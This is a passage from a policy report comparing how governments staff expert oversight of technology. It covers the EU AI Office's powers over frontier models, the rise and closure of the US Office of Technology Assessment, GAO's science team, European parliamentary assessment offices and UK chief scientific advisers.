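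Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from developers. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

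This is close to the power that campaigners want for AISI, but the Act does not give the office routine access to every model before release. On paper, AISI and the American centre get access to models earlier than the office does, as long as developers remain willing to provide it.

In 2024 the Commission planned for the AI Office to have more than 140 staff, and by 2025 it counted over 125. These totals overstate the office's technical strength because they include lawyers, economists and administrators, and because parts of the office promote European AI and have no supervisory role. The number of staff who could design and run an evaluation of a frontier model must be much smaller.

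For technical posts, the Commission has relied heavily on contract staff, who normally have to be EU citizens and can stay for up to six years. That limit is three times the term of AISI's senior recruits in 2025, and gives staff enough time to learn the job and apply what they have learned. But those who want to stay longer usually have to pass a general competition for permanent officials, which has little to do with testing models.

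Seconded national experts are the AI Office's other main source of staff. A national government or public body lends the Commission an employee, normally for up to four years, and keeps paying the salary, while the Commission adds an allowance. The expert then returns to a public employer rather than an AI company. But a government with a leading AI company in its country may have views on how strictly the Commission treats that company, so the expert's loyalties could still be divided.

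The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who serve two-year renewable terms and may not have ties to any AI developer. They advise the office on evaluation methods and on which models pose serious risks. They can also send it a "qualified alert" about a model that they think endangers people across the EU. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, but the alert is a formal warning on record from people whose careers it does not control. The American arrangements include no equivalent. A part-time panel cannot replace staff, because someone in the office has to follow up the alert, ask the developer the right questions and recognise a poor answer.

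By December 2026 the office had held its enforcement powers for four months, too short to judge how well it uses them. The hardest test of its staff would be a contested case. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, and the office's engineers would then have to defend their results against experts hired by the company to dispute them.

### What keeps the staff

Legislation seems to protect an agency's duties better than its staffing. The AI Act requires the Commission to supervise frontier models, so a new commissioner who lost interest would still have to find people to do it. The American centre has no such duty, so one commerce secretary could rename and redirect it. But CISA has its own statute and still lost a third of its staff. H.R. 9363 would make the American centre harder to close, but an administration could still leave its posts empty.

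More money would probably help the American centre sooner than a new statute would. A $10 million budget cannot support several people for each kind of test, so one resignation can end a line of work. The EU sets its spending in seven-year frameworks (the current one runs to the end of 2027), so the AI Office can offer multi-year contracts with more confidence than an American agency that waits for Congress to fund it every autumn.

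The value of being close to political leaders is harder to weigh. It helped AISI grow under both main parties, but in Washington it led to Burns losing the directorship within days. A regulator has more distance from ministers, but its decisions create opponents, and the American centre's mandate includes resisting foreign rules of the kind the AI Office enforces. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. It therefore proposes that accredited private auditors test models and that a federal clearinghouse assign them, so that developers cannot choose their own. This might protect the testers from the White House, but the clearinghouse would still need public employees who can tell a good auditor from a bad one.

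## Technology assessment offices in legislatures

The bodies that test AI models in Britain, the United States and the EU all belong to the executive. Legislators can read what these bodies publish but can't direct their work, and the American one has largely stopped publishing. Some legislatures have their own technology assessment offices, whose analysts set out policy options but leave the choice to elected members. The best known, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), worked for Congress for 23 years, until Congress stopped funding it.

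### How OTA was set up

In the 1960s, Congress was voting on nuclear, space and weapons programmes that few members understood. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money. Congress had no equivalent of the president's own advisers. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress early indications of a technology's good and bad effects.

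*The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes the legal safeguards against party control of OTA. Six senators and six representatives sat on OTA's board, with equal numbers from each party in each chamber, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years, could dismiss the director early, and could subpoena witnesses and documents. A separate advisory council had ten members from outside government, along with the heads of GAO and CRS, which answers members' research questions. Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start an assessment, although a chair could act on behalf of the committee's minority.

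OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for the office's last decade. Contractors supplied much of the specialist knowledge, since no office that size could employ an expert on everything from vaccines to missiles. The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff assessed evidence produced by others. The job required what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise (the ability to discuss a field with its specialists) more than contributory expertise (the ability to contribute to the field).

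The office took several years to settle on its role. According to an encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, the second director, Russell Peterson, wanted to choose broad subjects himself and lasted barely a year because the board resented his independence. John Gibbons, who succeeded him in 1979, worked mainly on subjects that committees requested.

### One assessment from request to delivery

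OTA's most contentious work concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1984 OTA published a background paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, who judged a near-perfect defence too unlikely to serve as a basis for national policy. Officials from the SDI programme and scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory disputed his technical claims. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the paper, and they commended it and advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that the three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

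In December 1985 Congress asked OTA for a fuller study of whether such a system could work and survive an attack. For an assessment like this, OTA assembled a small staff team and an advisory panel of outsiders with differing interests and views. The panel did not have to agree with the result. Contractors wrote papers on particular questions, the team drafted the report, and the panel and other reviewers criticised the drafts. The director then sent the final version to the board, which decided whether to release it.

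OTA delivered the classified version in August 1987, 20 months after the request. It then spent months arguing with the Pentagon over what it could publish, and the public version came out in 1988 without its last chapters. One of its main findings was that nobody could test the system's software under real conditions before a war, so there was a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it.

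Twenty months was fairly normal, since OTA's reports generally took 18 months or more. OTA produced about 750 publications in 22 years of funding, or 34 a year. At its 1995 budget, that is roughly $600,000 per publication. The total includes short papers and workshop proceedings, so a full assessment probably cost a good deal more.

### Was the work good, and did Congress use it?

The best evidence of OTA's competence comes from people with little reason to praise it. The same Heritage paper that attacked the missile study found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of Congress's other analytical agencies. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who sat on OTA's board, told colleagues in 1995 that 58% of its staff had PhDs, compared with 4% of GAO's.

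Some of OTA's findings also closely match later laws. In 1979 it reported that vaccinating older people against pneumococcal pneumonia would be worth the cost. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, then paid for almost no preventive care, but Congress extended it to cover the vaccine in 1980. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen employees. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from doing so. The vaccine case is stronger evidence of OTA's influence because the law came quickly and did what the study supported, whereas trade unions and civil liberties groups also campaigned for the polygraph law during the five years before it passed.

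The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* claims that OTA's reports were vital in evaluating the Clean Air Act and the Foreign Assistance Act. The centre campaigns for OTA's return, and its claim is weaker because it doesn't name a clause that an OTA report changed. Many reports may have had little effect. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw OTA's budget, passed on complaints from colleagues that its studies were mediocre and mostly gathered dust in a warehouse. OTA improved under Gibbons, but it never systematically counted the decisions it influenced.

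### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, taking the House for the first time in 40 years, and promised to shrink the government. The following year they removed all funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) except $3.6 million to close it. The office shut on 29 September 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

Slowness does little to explain OTA's closure, although many people, including some of OTA's supporters, cite it as the cause. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. The complaint was fair, but people had made it for years while OTA's budget grew, and Congress could have demanded faster reports. In OTA's early days, critics had complained that it produced too many short analyses. In the 1995 debate, the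 main charge was that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written as the closure approached, notes that critics had raised very similar objections before OTA existed.

Perceived partisanship fits the timing better, because the party that thought OTA biased had just taken power. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of concentrating on Senator Edward Kennedy's interests and endorsing his views. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its missile work "pernicious and distorted". In *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, said the missile studies were part of the reason it got into trouble. But several Republicans, including Grassley, defended OTA in 1995, and the Heritage paper had asked for a review of it, not its abolition. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in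 the House, conceded that OTA had done "a good job", though he might have found it easier to say that than to call the staff biased.

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) argues that experts who work for politicians do not inevitably become politicised. On Bimber's theory, an adviser with one boss gains by supporting the boss's policies, but the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for dozens of committees whose leaders disagreed with each other, so neutrality was its safest course as well as a professional ideal. OTA became more careful about staying neutral over time. But politicians have little reason to fight for an office that avoids taking their side.

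OTA's narrow clientele made this worse. Most of its requests came from committee chairs, so an ordinary member could serve for years without needing it, whereas CRS answers questions from any member. In January 1995 the Democratic chairs who had requested OTA's recent work lost their posts, and the new House leaders did not formally appoint members to OTA's board.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had some defenders. One of the last chances to save its staff was a proposal by Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, to move most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). The plan would have cut 50 of OTA's 190 jobs and reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million. CRS's accounts conflict on whether the House passed his amendment, but a 1995 Senate committee report records that it did. The Senate committee opposed the transfer because it thought a merger would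 substantially harm CRS, which was part of the reason the final law left it out.

The need for a symbolic cut best explains why OTA was closed. OTA cost less than 1% of Congress's budget, so closing it saved very little. But it allowed a party that planned to cut other people's programmes to show that it had started with its own, and abolishing an entire agency showed this more clearly than trimming several. A week after OTA lost its funding, Morgan wrote that it was small and "got lost in the dust of the political stampede".

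Congress closed OTA in 1995 as part of a budget drive, and chose it instead of GAO or CRS because it had a narrow clientele. Suspicion of bias probably made Republican leaders less willing to rescue it. It is harder to say whether they would have spared an office they fully trusted, because the budget drive and the change of party happened at the same time.

### What happened to the expertise

Most of OTA's staff went to universities, other agencies and private employers. The law that closed the office provided for disposing of its library and equipment, but no agency took over the staff as a group. Public archives preserved the reports, and GAO later began doing similar studies. OTA's contacts and its knowledge of what committees needed were harder to keep because the people who had them left.

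Congress had assumed that other bodies would fill the gap left by OTA. It turned more often to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The National Academies usually recommend one course of action by consensus, while many legislators want to see the options and choose for themselves. In 1999 CRS spread most of its science analysts among its policy divisions. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, thinks this diluted CRS's science coverage, though CRS managers argued that it made the analysis more comprehensive.

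Meanwhile, Congress was losing staff who could use technical advice. The National Academy of Public Administration (2019), a non-profit that Congress had asked to review the problem, found that the number of committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It described the result as a loss of "absorptive capacity", a term from Cohen and Levinthal. Their idea of lockout suggests that the loss was partly self-perpetuating.

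### Why attempts to revive OTA failed

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so reviving OTA would mainly take money and a new board. Congress has revived a defunded agency before. It stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, another small agency, in 1995 and restarted it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

The closest attempts came in 2018 and 2019. In 2018, an amendment to give OTA $2.5 million lost by 195 votes to 217 (Bill Sponsor, *House Amendment 761 to House Bill 5895*, 2018). The next year the House, by then under Democratic control, approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. Mark Takano, the California Democrat behind both attempts, also introduced a bill to rename and redesign the office. He told Bloomberg Government that he wanted to "shed the baggage of the past" (*Reboot of Capitol Hill’s Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group*).

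The House bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment has drawn little Republican support. Duffany reports that 50 Democrats and one Republican co-sponsored the first version. The second version had 31 co-sponsors and the third had 11, all of them Democrats. The third got no further than the committee that received it in July 2023, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). Takano has since introduced the bill again, FedScoop reported. In the Senate, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had sponsored earlier versions, but his staff said in 2025 that he did not intend to do so again.

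*Science and Congress*, a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, identified Republicans' belief that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had been biased as the main reason they opposed its return. A bill to restore OTA that has almost no Republican support tends to reinforce that belief. Since 2019, opponents have also had the easier argument that the Government Accountability Office already does OTA's job.

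The National Academy of Public Administration took two decades of instructions to GAO as a sign of what Congress wanted, and did not evaluate the case for reviving OTA. McCord (2019), a member of its review panel, testified in *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* that a revived OTA might struggle to do its job without a consensus behind it. The warning is sensible because an office that one party restores is an obvious target when the other wins.

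### GAO's science and technology team

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) took up technology assessment cautiously. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO chose to study fingerprint, face and other biometric checks at the border. It consulted 35 outside experts and published the result in November 2002, five months after its deadline. In the 18 years to April 2020, it published only 16 assessments.

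In January 2019, with encouragement from Congress, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team had 49 people that year and 129 by July 2022. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025, including 42 with PhDs. The projected total is more than OTA's permanent staff, although the GAO team also audits federal science programmes. GAO does not appear to have published a figure for 2026.

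A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found gaps in four kinds of support for Congress: short and medium-length reports, consultation, contact with outside experts, and early warning about new technologies. It recommended expanding the technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), strengthening quick-turnaround work at the Congressional Research Service, and creating an office under a congressional science adviser to help committees recruit technical staff. GAO expanded its team, but Congress has not created the office. In 2025 GAO judged that it had "substantially closed" the gaps. The team has become more active, but GAO was assessing its own work, and it can do little about the number of experts on committee staffs.

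By early 2025 the GAO team had published 32 full assessments and 53 two-page "Spotlights", which usually take about three months. It gave more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, some within 24 hours. In 2023 and 2024 GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills, with AI a growing part of that work, and they advised one committee continuously for six months on several AI bills. OTA also gave briefings and testimony but was known mainly for long reports, so the new team's faster work partly addresses the complaint about slowness.

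Much of the work of GAO's technology assessment team has concerned AI, including medical uses, drug development, weather forecasting, and the training, commercial development and environmental effects of generative models. The team also published a Spotlight on AI agents in September 2025. These publications help legislators understand the technology, but they rarely include checks of a particular developer's claims. GAO is free to do more. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, completed in October 2026, was a covert test that used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. A different GAO team may have run the test, but it shows that Congress's own staff can examine AI products without asking the companies first. Such work might have been difficult for OTA, which was barred by law from running test facilities.

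Some evidence suggests that Congress uses the team. When legislators were debating the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support semiconductor manufacturing, the team compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) reports that the final law reflected many of them. With that many options, though, some overlap was likely even if legislators hadn't read them. A better test would be whether Congress adopted an option that no committee was considering until GAO proposed it.

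### What GAO does not replace

Grassley predicted in 1995 that OTA's work would migrate to GAO and warned that GAO's staff and traditions suited audits. An auditor compares what an agency did with what it should have done, while a technology assessor has to work out what might happen and which values are at stake, often with no agreed standard. GAO has since hired many scientists, and its assessments now offer policy options, so the objection is weaker. Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, still doubted in 2019 that an audit culture could adapt to questions of values and long-range forecasting.

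GAO also has no equivalent of OTA's board, whose twelve legislators, half from each party, approved OTA's projects and could vouch for them to colleagues. GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term and is more independent of day-to-day politics, but fewer legislators have a personal stake in the science team. Daniel Schuman, who co-wrote a plan for a modern OTA, told Duffany that technology assessment should have its own budget line and closer ties to members' needs.

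The science team's future depends on GAO's. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49%. Gene Dodaro, then the comptroller general, warned that this would force GAO to cut back its investment in science and technology and stop all technical assistance. Congress kept the budget flat instead, but costs rose. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, asked for 6% more money but still expected GAO's workforce to be 10% smaller than in 2024. FedScoop reported that more than 120 employees took early retirement or buyouts in the first round of offers. President Trump has nominated a White House budget official to succeed Dodaro, and Senate Democrats have criticised the selection process. If senators come to see GAO as partisan, its science team could be seen as partisan too, as OTA was, even if the team has published nothing controversial.

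A draft bill would give the team firmer legal standing. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) describes a plan to establish the team in law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year and a fellowship programme. GAO's pay and benefits average about $233,000 per employee, so the money would cover about 58 people, a third of the 175 that GAO projected. GAO would have to pay for the rest from its general budget. A founding statute also does not guarantee funding, since OTA's is still in force but Congress no longer funds the office.

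### Offices in Europe

European parliaments built smaller offices and made different choices about who employs the experts.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with temporary funding from charities, companies and other outside supporters, after the government declined to pay for it. Parliament began funding it a few years at a time in the early 1990s and made it permanent in 2001, when members had had more than a decade to judge its work directly. POST is best known for its four-page briefings, called POSTnotes, which specialists review before publication. PhD students on placements of about three months help its small staff. A board of MPs, peers and outside experts oversees the choice of subjects.

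Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, contracts out technology assessment. A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB, its German initials) since 1990, and has to win a new contract about every five years. A parliamentary committee chooses the subjects, generally by consensus, with a member from each party group involved. TAB's studies are long and often take a year or two, much as OTA's did. The arrangement gives the Bundestag access to many more researchers than it employs, and the researchers can keep their careers if the contract ends. However, much of the expertise belongs to the institute, so the Bundestag could lose it by changing contractors.

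The European Parliament's office, STOA, dates from 1987 and relies even more on outsiders. A panel of members picks the subjects, a small secretariat inside the Parliament's research service manages the projects, and universities or consultants write many of the studies. Using outside researchers makes it easy to find a specialist in a new field, but the secretariat needs enough knowledge of its own to choose the right contractor and notice a weak study.

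The Danish Board of Technology, which the Danish parliament created in 1986, consulted the public as well as experts. In its "consensus conferences", about 15 citizens spent several days questioning specialists and then wrote their own recommendations. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, parliament excluded projects on genetically modified animals from a national research programme. Despite this influence, the board lost its state funding from 2012 as the government looked for savings, and it became a non-profit foundation funded by project contracts. The foundation kept much of the board's method, but parliament no longer had an assessment office it could count on to take up a question.

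| Office | Founded | Host | Staff | Typical product | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 1972 | Separate agency of Congress | Up to 143, plus contractors | Assessment of 100–300 pages | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| GAO team | 2019 | GAO | 175 projected for 2025 | Assessment or two-page Spotlight | Active, but not established in law |
| POST | 1989 | UK Parliament | Small team and PhD placements | Four-page briefing | Permanent since 2001 |
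| TAB | 1990 | Research institute in Karlsruhe | Small team at the institute | Long study | Active, on renewable contracts |
| STOA | 1987 | European Parliament | Small secretariat and contractors | Commissioned study | Active |
| Danish Board | 1986 | Separate public body | Small team and citizen panels | Citizens' report | Lost its state funding from 2012 |

### Which features go with survival

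The two offices that lost their funding were separate organisations with budgets that politicians could cut in a single decision. The four survivors are all part of larger organisations, and POST became permanent only after Parliament had brought it in-house. A host organisation shares administrative costs with the office and makes it a less visible target for cuts, but it can also shrink the office without a vote that would alert the office's supporters.

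Technology assessment offices do not seem to need short reports to survive. POST writes briefings that MPs can read quickly, but TAB has lasted more than 35 years with studies as slow as OTA's, which is further reason to doubt that OTA was closed for being slow. A board with members from several parties is not enough to protect an office, since OTA had the most carefully balanced board of all. Low cost is not a reliable defence either, since it did not protect the Danish board.

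Consensus among the parties probably matters more than the formal balance of a board. In Germany, the party groups agree on subjects before work begins, so each has a say, and coalition governments give the parties a reason to keep cooperating. In the United States, one party can win both chambers of Congress and then cut what it associates with its opponents. If this is right, other countries can't simply copy the German design, because much of its strength comes from the political system around it.

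Six cases are too few to show why some offices lost their funding. If two of the six had lost it at random, the chance that they would be exactly the two separate organisations is 1 in 15. That would be modest evidence if independence had been the only feature considered, but anyone who compares hosts, budgets, boards and report lengths has a fair chance of finding one that happens to match. The features also overlap, and the GAO team is too new to show that it will last. The case for housing an office inside a larger body therefore rests more on the details of what happened in Washington and London than on the number of offices that fit the pattern.

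### Are slow reports any use for AI?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *AI and Cybersecurity* on 20 November 2026. The work took at least seven months, as the subject had already appeared in GAO's budget testimony in April. Staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed specialists, and held a multi-day meeting with experts from government, industry and universities. They produced 16 policy options, such as requiring human authorisation before an AI system takes a drastic security measure, and expanding the facilities for testing AI.

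The assessment came out too late to inform the British ministers' warning in April, President Trump's executive order in June or the Commerce Department's ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An 18-month study in OTA's style would not appear until October 2027, even if it had started in April 2026.

But the assessment is still relevant. It covers attacks from February and June 2026, so the team evidently kept updating its draft. It also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI can attack or defend computer systems. This gap matters to the American agencies that now have to decide which models are dangerous enough for special treatment, and it will probably outlast several generations of models. The options on workforce skills and human authorisation should also remain useful for some time.

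A long report suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as who should be liable for an AI system's mistakes, how much electricity data centres will need, or what legal powers a testing body should have. Members of Congress who want to know what the newest model can do instead need a briefing within days, based on tests that someone else has already run. An assessment office could also publish its findings in stages, for example by releasing the results of an expert meeting within weeks and updating the chapter on capabilities twice a year.

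Replacing long studies with short ones would be a mistake. After GAO published an assessment of fusion energy in 2023, its staff were able to advise congressional offices on the subject quickly because they had already spent months on it. A legislature that pays only for two-page summaries may get them promptly for a few years while the people who write them fall further behind the field.

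## Chief scientific advisers and their networks

Ministers need expert advice as much as legislators do. Some governments provide it through a chief scientific adviser, a senior scientist who brings outside evidence into government decisions. Britain has an adviser in nearly every ministry and a central office that connects them. Some of these advisers have changed important decisions, but their time, money and access to ministers vary widely.

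### What the job involves

In the UK, the government chief scientific adviser advises the prime minister and the Cabinet, and departmental advisers advise individual ministries. The government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* (2025) says that a departmental adviser should usually be a distinguished scientist or engineer from outside government. Advisers normally serve three to five years. They challenge the ministry's use of evidence, oversee its science and keep it in touch with research elsewhere.

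Many advisers keep a university post. Lucy Chappell, the health ministry's adviser, spends 80% of her time in government and the rest as a professor of obstetrics who still works in the health service. The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group for science, recommends this kind of double life in *CaSE Reviews Advisory Network in Whitehall* (2023). It keeps advisers up to date and gives them a career to return to, so they don't depend on promotion in the civil service. Technically, Chappell is on secondment, but a university has much less at stake in most government decisions than an AI company has in AI rules. (It isn't always disinterested. Chappell also runs the main public funder of health research, which gives grants to universities.)

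In January 2025, three ministries with large science budgets gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025). Their advisers had very different resources.

| Ministry | Staff | Research money | Last saw a minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 370 in three directorates, including analysts and data staff | About £2 billion | The week before |
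| Defence | 120–140, plus about 60 advisers spread through the ministry | About £500 million | Not in nearly four months |
| Science (DSIT) | A small team | No large budget of its own | Four days before |

The defence ministry had no permanent adviser at the time. Tamsin Mather, an Oxford volcanologist, was covering half of the job two days a week while the ministry recruited one. She told MPs she had not asked to see a minister, so none had refused, but an adviser who never meets ministers can influence them only through other officials. At the Treasury, the director general for growth acts as chief scientific adviser. McLean, the government's chief adviser, agreed with the committee's chair that this official helps the other advisers deal with the Treasury rather than giving it scientific advice. At least two of Britain's 15 main ministries therefore lacked a full scientific adviser of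 their own that month.

### One adviser becomes two dozen

Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist, became the first government chief scientific adviser in 1964. Most ministries appointed their own advisers only decades later, many after the BSE and foot-and-mouth epidemics in farm animals. By 2012 there were 14 departmental advisers. In March 2025 the network had 24 posts: the government's chief adviser, 15 in ministries, five in bodies such as the Food Standards Agency and the Met Office, and three in the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

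The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic shows what a well-placed adviser can do. Lord Jenkin, a former Conservative minister, described it in a 2012 House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Chief Scientific Advisers*). David King, then the government's chief adviser, found the agriculture ministry relying on methods 30 to 35 years old. He brought together epidemic modellers, virologists and logistics specialists, who recommended killing infected animals before laboratory tests confirmed the disease, and culling on neighbouring farms. King took this advice to Tony Blair, the prime minister, and then briefed the government's emergency committee up to twice a day. Cases fell quickly.

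King was a chemist, so he helped by finding the right specialists and getting them heard. But the last case did not occur until the end of September, and some veterinary scientists still argue that the wider cull killed many healthy animals unnecessarily. An adviser who chooses the experts also influences which side of a scientific dispute ministers hear.

Departmental advisers report to a manager in their own ministry, usually its most senior official, and have what McLean calls a "dotted line" to her. She sits on the panels that appoint them and meets them as a group every week. The Government Office for Science, which she heads, organises these meetings and monthly ones for the advisers' deputies and staff. Stuart Wainwright, its former director, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the office also advises the centre of government and helps ministries recruit their advisers (*Transcript of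 Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023*, 2023).

McLean also moves advisers between subjects. After the 2024 election she asked that one or two of them join the board of each of the government's five "missions", its main policy goals. Chris Johnson, the science ministry's adviser and a software engineer, joined the health mission and worked on what happens to ambulances when hospital beds are full. An outsider may notice things that specialists miss, but these assignments also add work for advisers who have only a few days a week.

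In a serious emergency, ministers meet in a committee known as COBR, which can ask the government's chief scientific adviser to convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The adviser chairs SAGE and reports its conclusions to COBR. SAGE has no fixed membership. It draws its members from government, universities and industry, and they can differ between a flood and an epidemic.

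### What the Lords found in 2012

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee investigated departmental advisers after the defence ministry downgraded its adviser's rank and the culture ministry failed to appoint one. The committee's chair, Lord Krebs, said an adviser needed authority, independence and access. The committee had heard of several who did not take part in important policy discussions or who rarely or never saw their secretary of state. The Register's *Stop snubbing top scientists' advice, Lords tell MPs* (2012) lists offshore wind, identity cards and homeopathy among the subjects on which ministries had ignored or sidelined their advisers. Ministries often consulted advisers only when a policy was nearly complete.

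Only five advisers directly controlled their ministry's research budget, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *CaSE Evidence to Lords Inquiry into Departmental Scientific Advisers* (2011). In *Strengthening the role of Chief Scientific Advisers* (2012), the Lords committee called for advisers to have budgets, board seats, three-year terms and at least three days' work a week. It also wanted them to have a formal role in approving new policies, according to Chemistry World's *House of Lords says that science advisers need to be given funding*. The committee included several distinguished scientists, who can be expected to want more influence for scientists, but an adviser who can't see the minister is still of little use.

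The government fully accepted only eight of the committee's 19 recommendations and rejected the three that Krebs thought most important. It has since moved some way towards the committee's position.

| What the Lords wanted in 2012 | What the guidance said in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every adviser comes from outside the civil service | Usually from outside, and ministries advertise every post externally |
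| Rank of director general or higher | Typically director or director general |
| A regular seat on the ministry's board | On the executive board "where appropriate", and typically advising the main board |
| A budget to commission advice and evidence | At a minimum, some influence over research spending |

Each concession has a qualification that a reluctant ministry could use, which helps explain why the three advisers' resources still differed so much in 2025.

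The Lords did not settle whether an adviser may disagree with the government in public. In the 2012 debate, Jenkin said that David MacKay, the energy ministry's adviser, had given frank evidence to an earlier Lords inquiry that differed from a civil servant's. The civil servant complained, and the ministry's top official reprimanded MacKay. MacKay later told the committee that he now kept such views for discussions inside the ministry, where he felt people listened to him. The government replied that such disagreements were not a significant problem.

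MacKay may well have had more influence in private, but outsiders could no longer tell whether the ministry was following his advice. Under the 2025 guidance, advisers should raise concerns about their ministry's science with their managers first and then, if necessary, with the government's chief adviser, though ministries should explain their reasons publicly when a decision appears to go against scientific advice. If an AI adviser noticed that ministers had left a caveat out of a public warning, as happened with AISI's test in April 2026, the guidance would provide a way to object but no obvious way to tell the public.

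### The 2019 review and later results

In November 2019 the Government Office for Science and the Treasury published a joint review, *Realising our ambition through science*, with 15 recommendations, including that the civil service plan for the scientific skills it would need. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said there were "pockets of excellence" but science was "weak and fragmented in some departments" (Global Government Forum, *Official review aims to boost science capability in UK government*, 2020). Nearly every ministry had an adviser by then, so appointing one had evidently not been enough to build a competent scientific staff.

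*A review of Government Science Capability* (2024), a progress update by the UK government, reported improvement, but progress was uneven. DSIT, which then housed AISI, approved its first science plan only in January 2025. When Johnson told MPs that he was about to begin an audit of DSIT's scientific and engineering skills, the department had existed for almost two years and he had been its adviser for only seven months.

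The government gives examples of advisers' success in *Chief Scientific Advisers Network in Action* (2025). One adviser helped raise the share of clinical trials that were on time and had enough participants from under 24% in October 2022 to over 79% by July 2023. The police chiefs' adviser improved how forces tried out new technology, which helped them win £240 million in the 2024 Budget. Four successes chosen by the government can't show how advisers usually perform. The adviser who worked on clinical trials was also a director general and the head of a large research funder, and could redirect money and staff as well as offer advice.

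Evidence from the defence ministry comes closer to showing that advice is used in decisions. Mather told MPs that the ministry's adviser and a committee of outside experts had stopped Morpheus, a project to buy a battlefield communications system, because it would not do what the armed forces needed. Stopping a purchase is a clearer sign of influence than contributing to a strategy, though this account also comes from the ministry itself.

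### Scientific advice during the pandemic

Covid-19 tested the whole system. The Government Office for Science (2024) told the public inquiry that the structure was sound and effective, with SAGE and its subgroups reporting through the chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer.

The inquiry was more critical. In its November 2025 findings on government decision-making, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), it praised SAGE for high-quality advice at extreme speed but found that SAGE had no systematic way to ensure a broad enough range of expertise. SAGE recruited through existing networks and professional contacts, and relied on people who could find time away from their normal jobs. At first, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also had no clear way to access its discussions.

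This is a weakness of networks in general. Knowing whom to call saves days in an emergency, but people tend to call those they already know. The inquiry recommended recruiting experts openly and giving all four governments a place on SAGE (reported by East Devon Watch). It also called for other technical advice to be as transparent as scientific advice. In 2026 the UK government broadly agreed with the recommendations.

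The Covid inquiry had argued in its earlier report on preparedness that governments need scientific advice all the time, not only once a disaster begins. McLean told MPs in January 2025 that groups of outside experts now challenge the government's register of national risks, which officials update continuously. Experts who already know the officials and the risk should be quicker to help in a crisis, and the government has time to recruit them openly before one begins.

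### Canada and the European Commission

Canada's Liberal government created the post of national science adviser in 2004 and gave it to Arthur Carty, a former head of the National Research Council. Carty reported to the prime minister until 2006, when a new Conservative government made him report to Industry Canada, an economic department. He said he then had no access to the highest levels of government for two years and the government had not asked for his advice, according to Physics Today's *Canada abolishes science adviser post* (2008). The government closed the office at the end of March 2008. It had lasted less than four years, according to Research Money's *Government closes Office of the National Science Advisor*.

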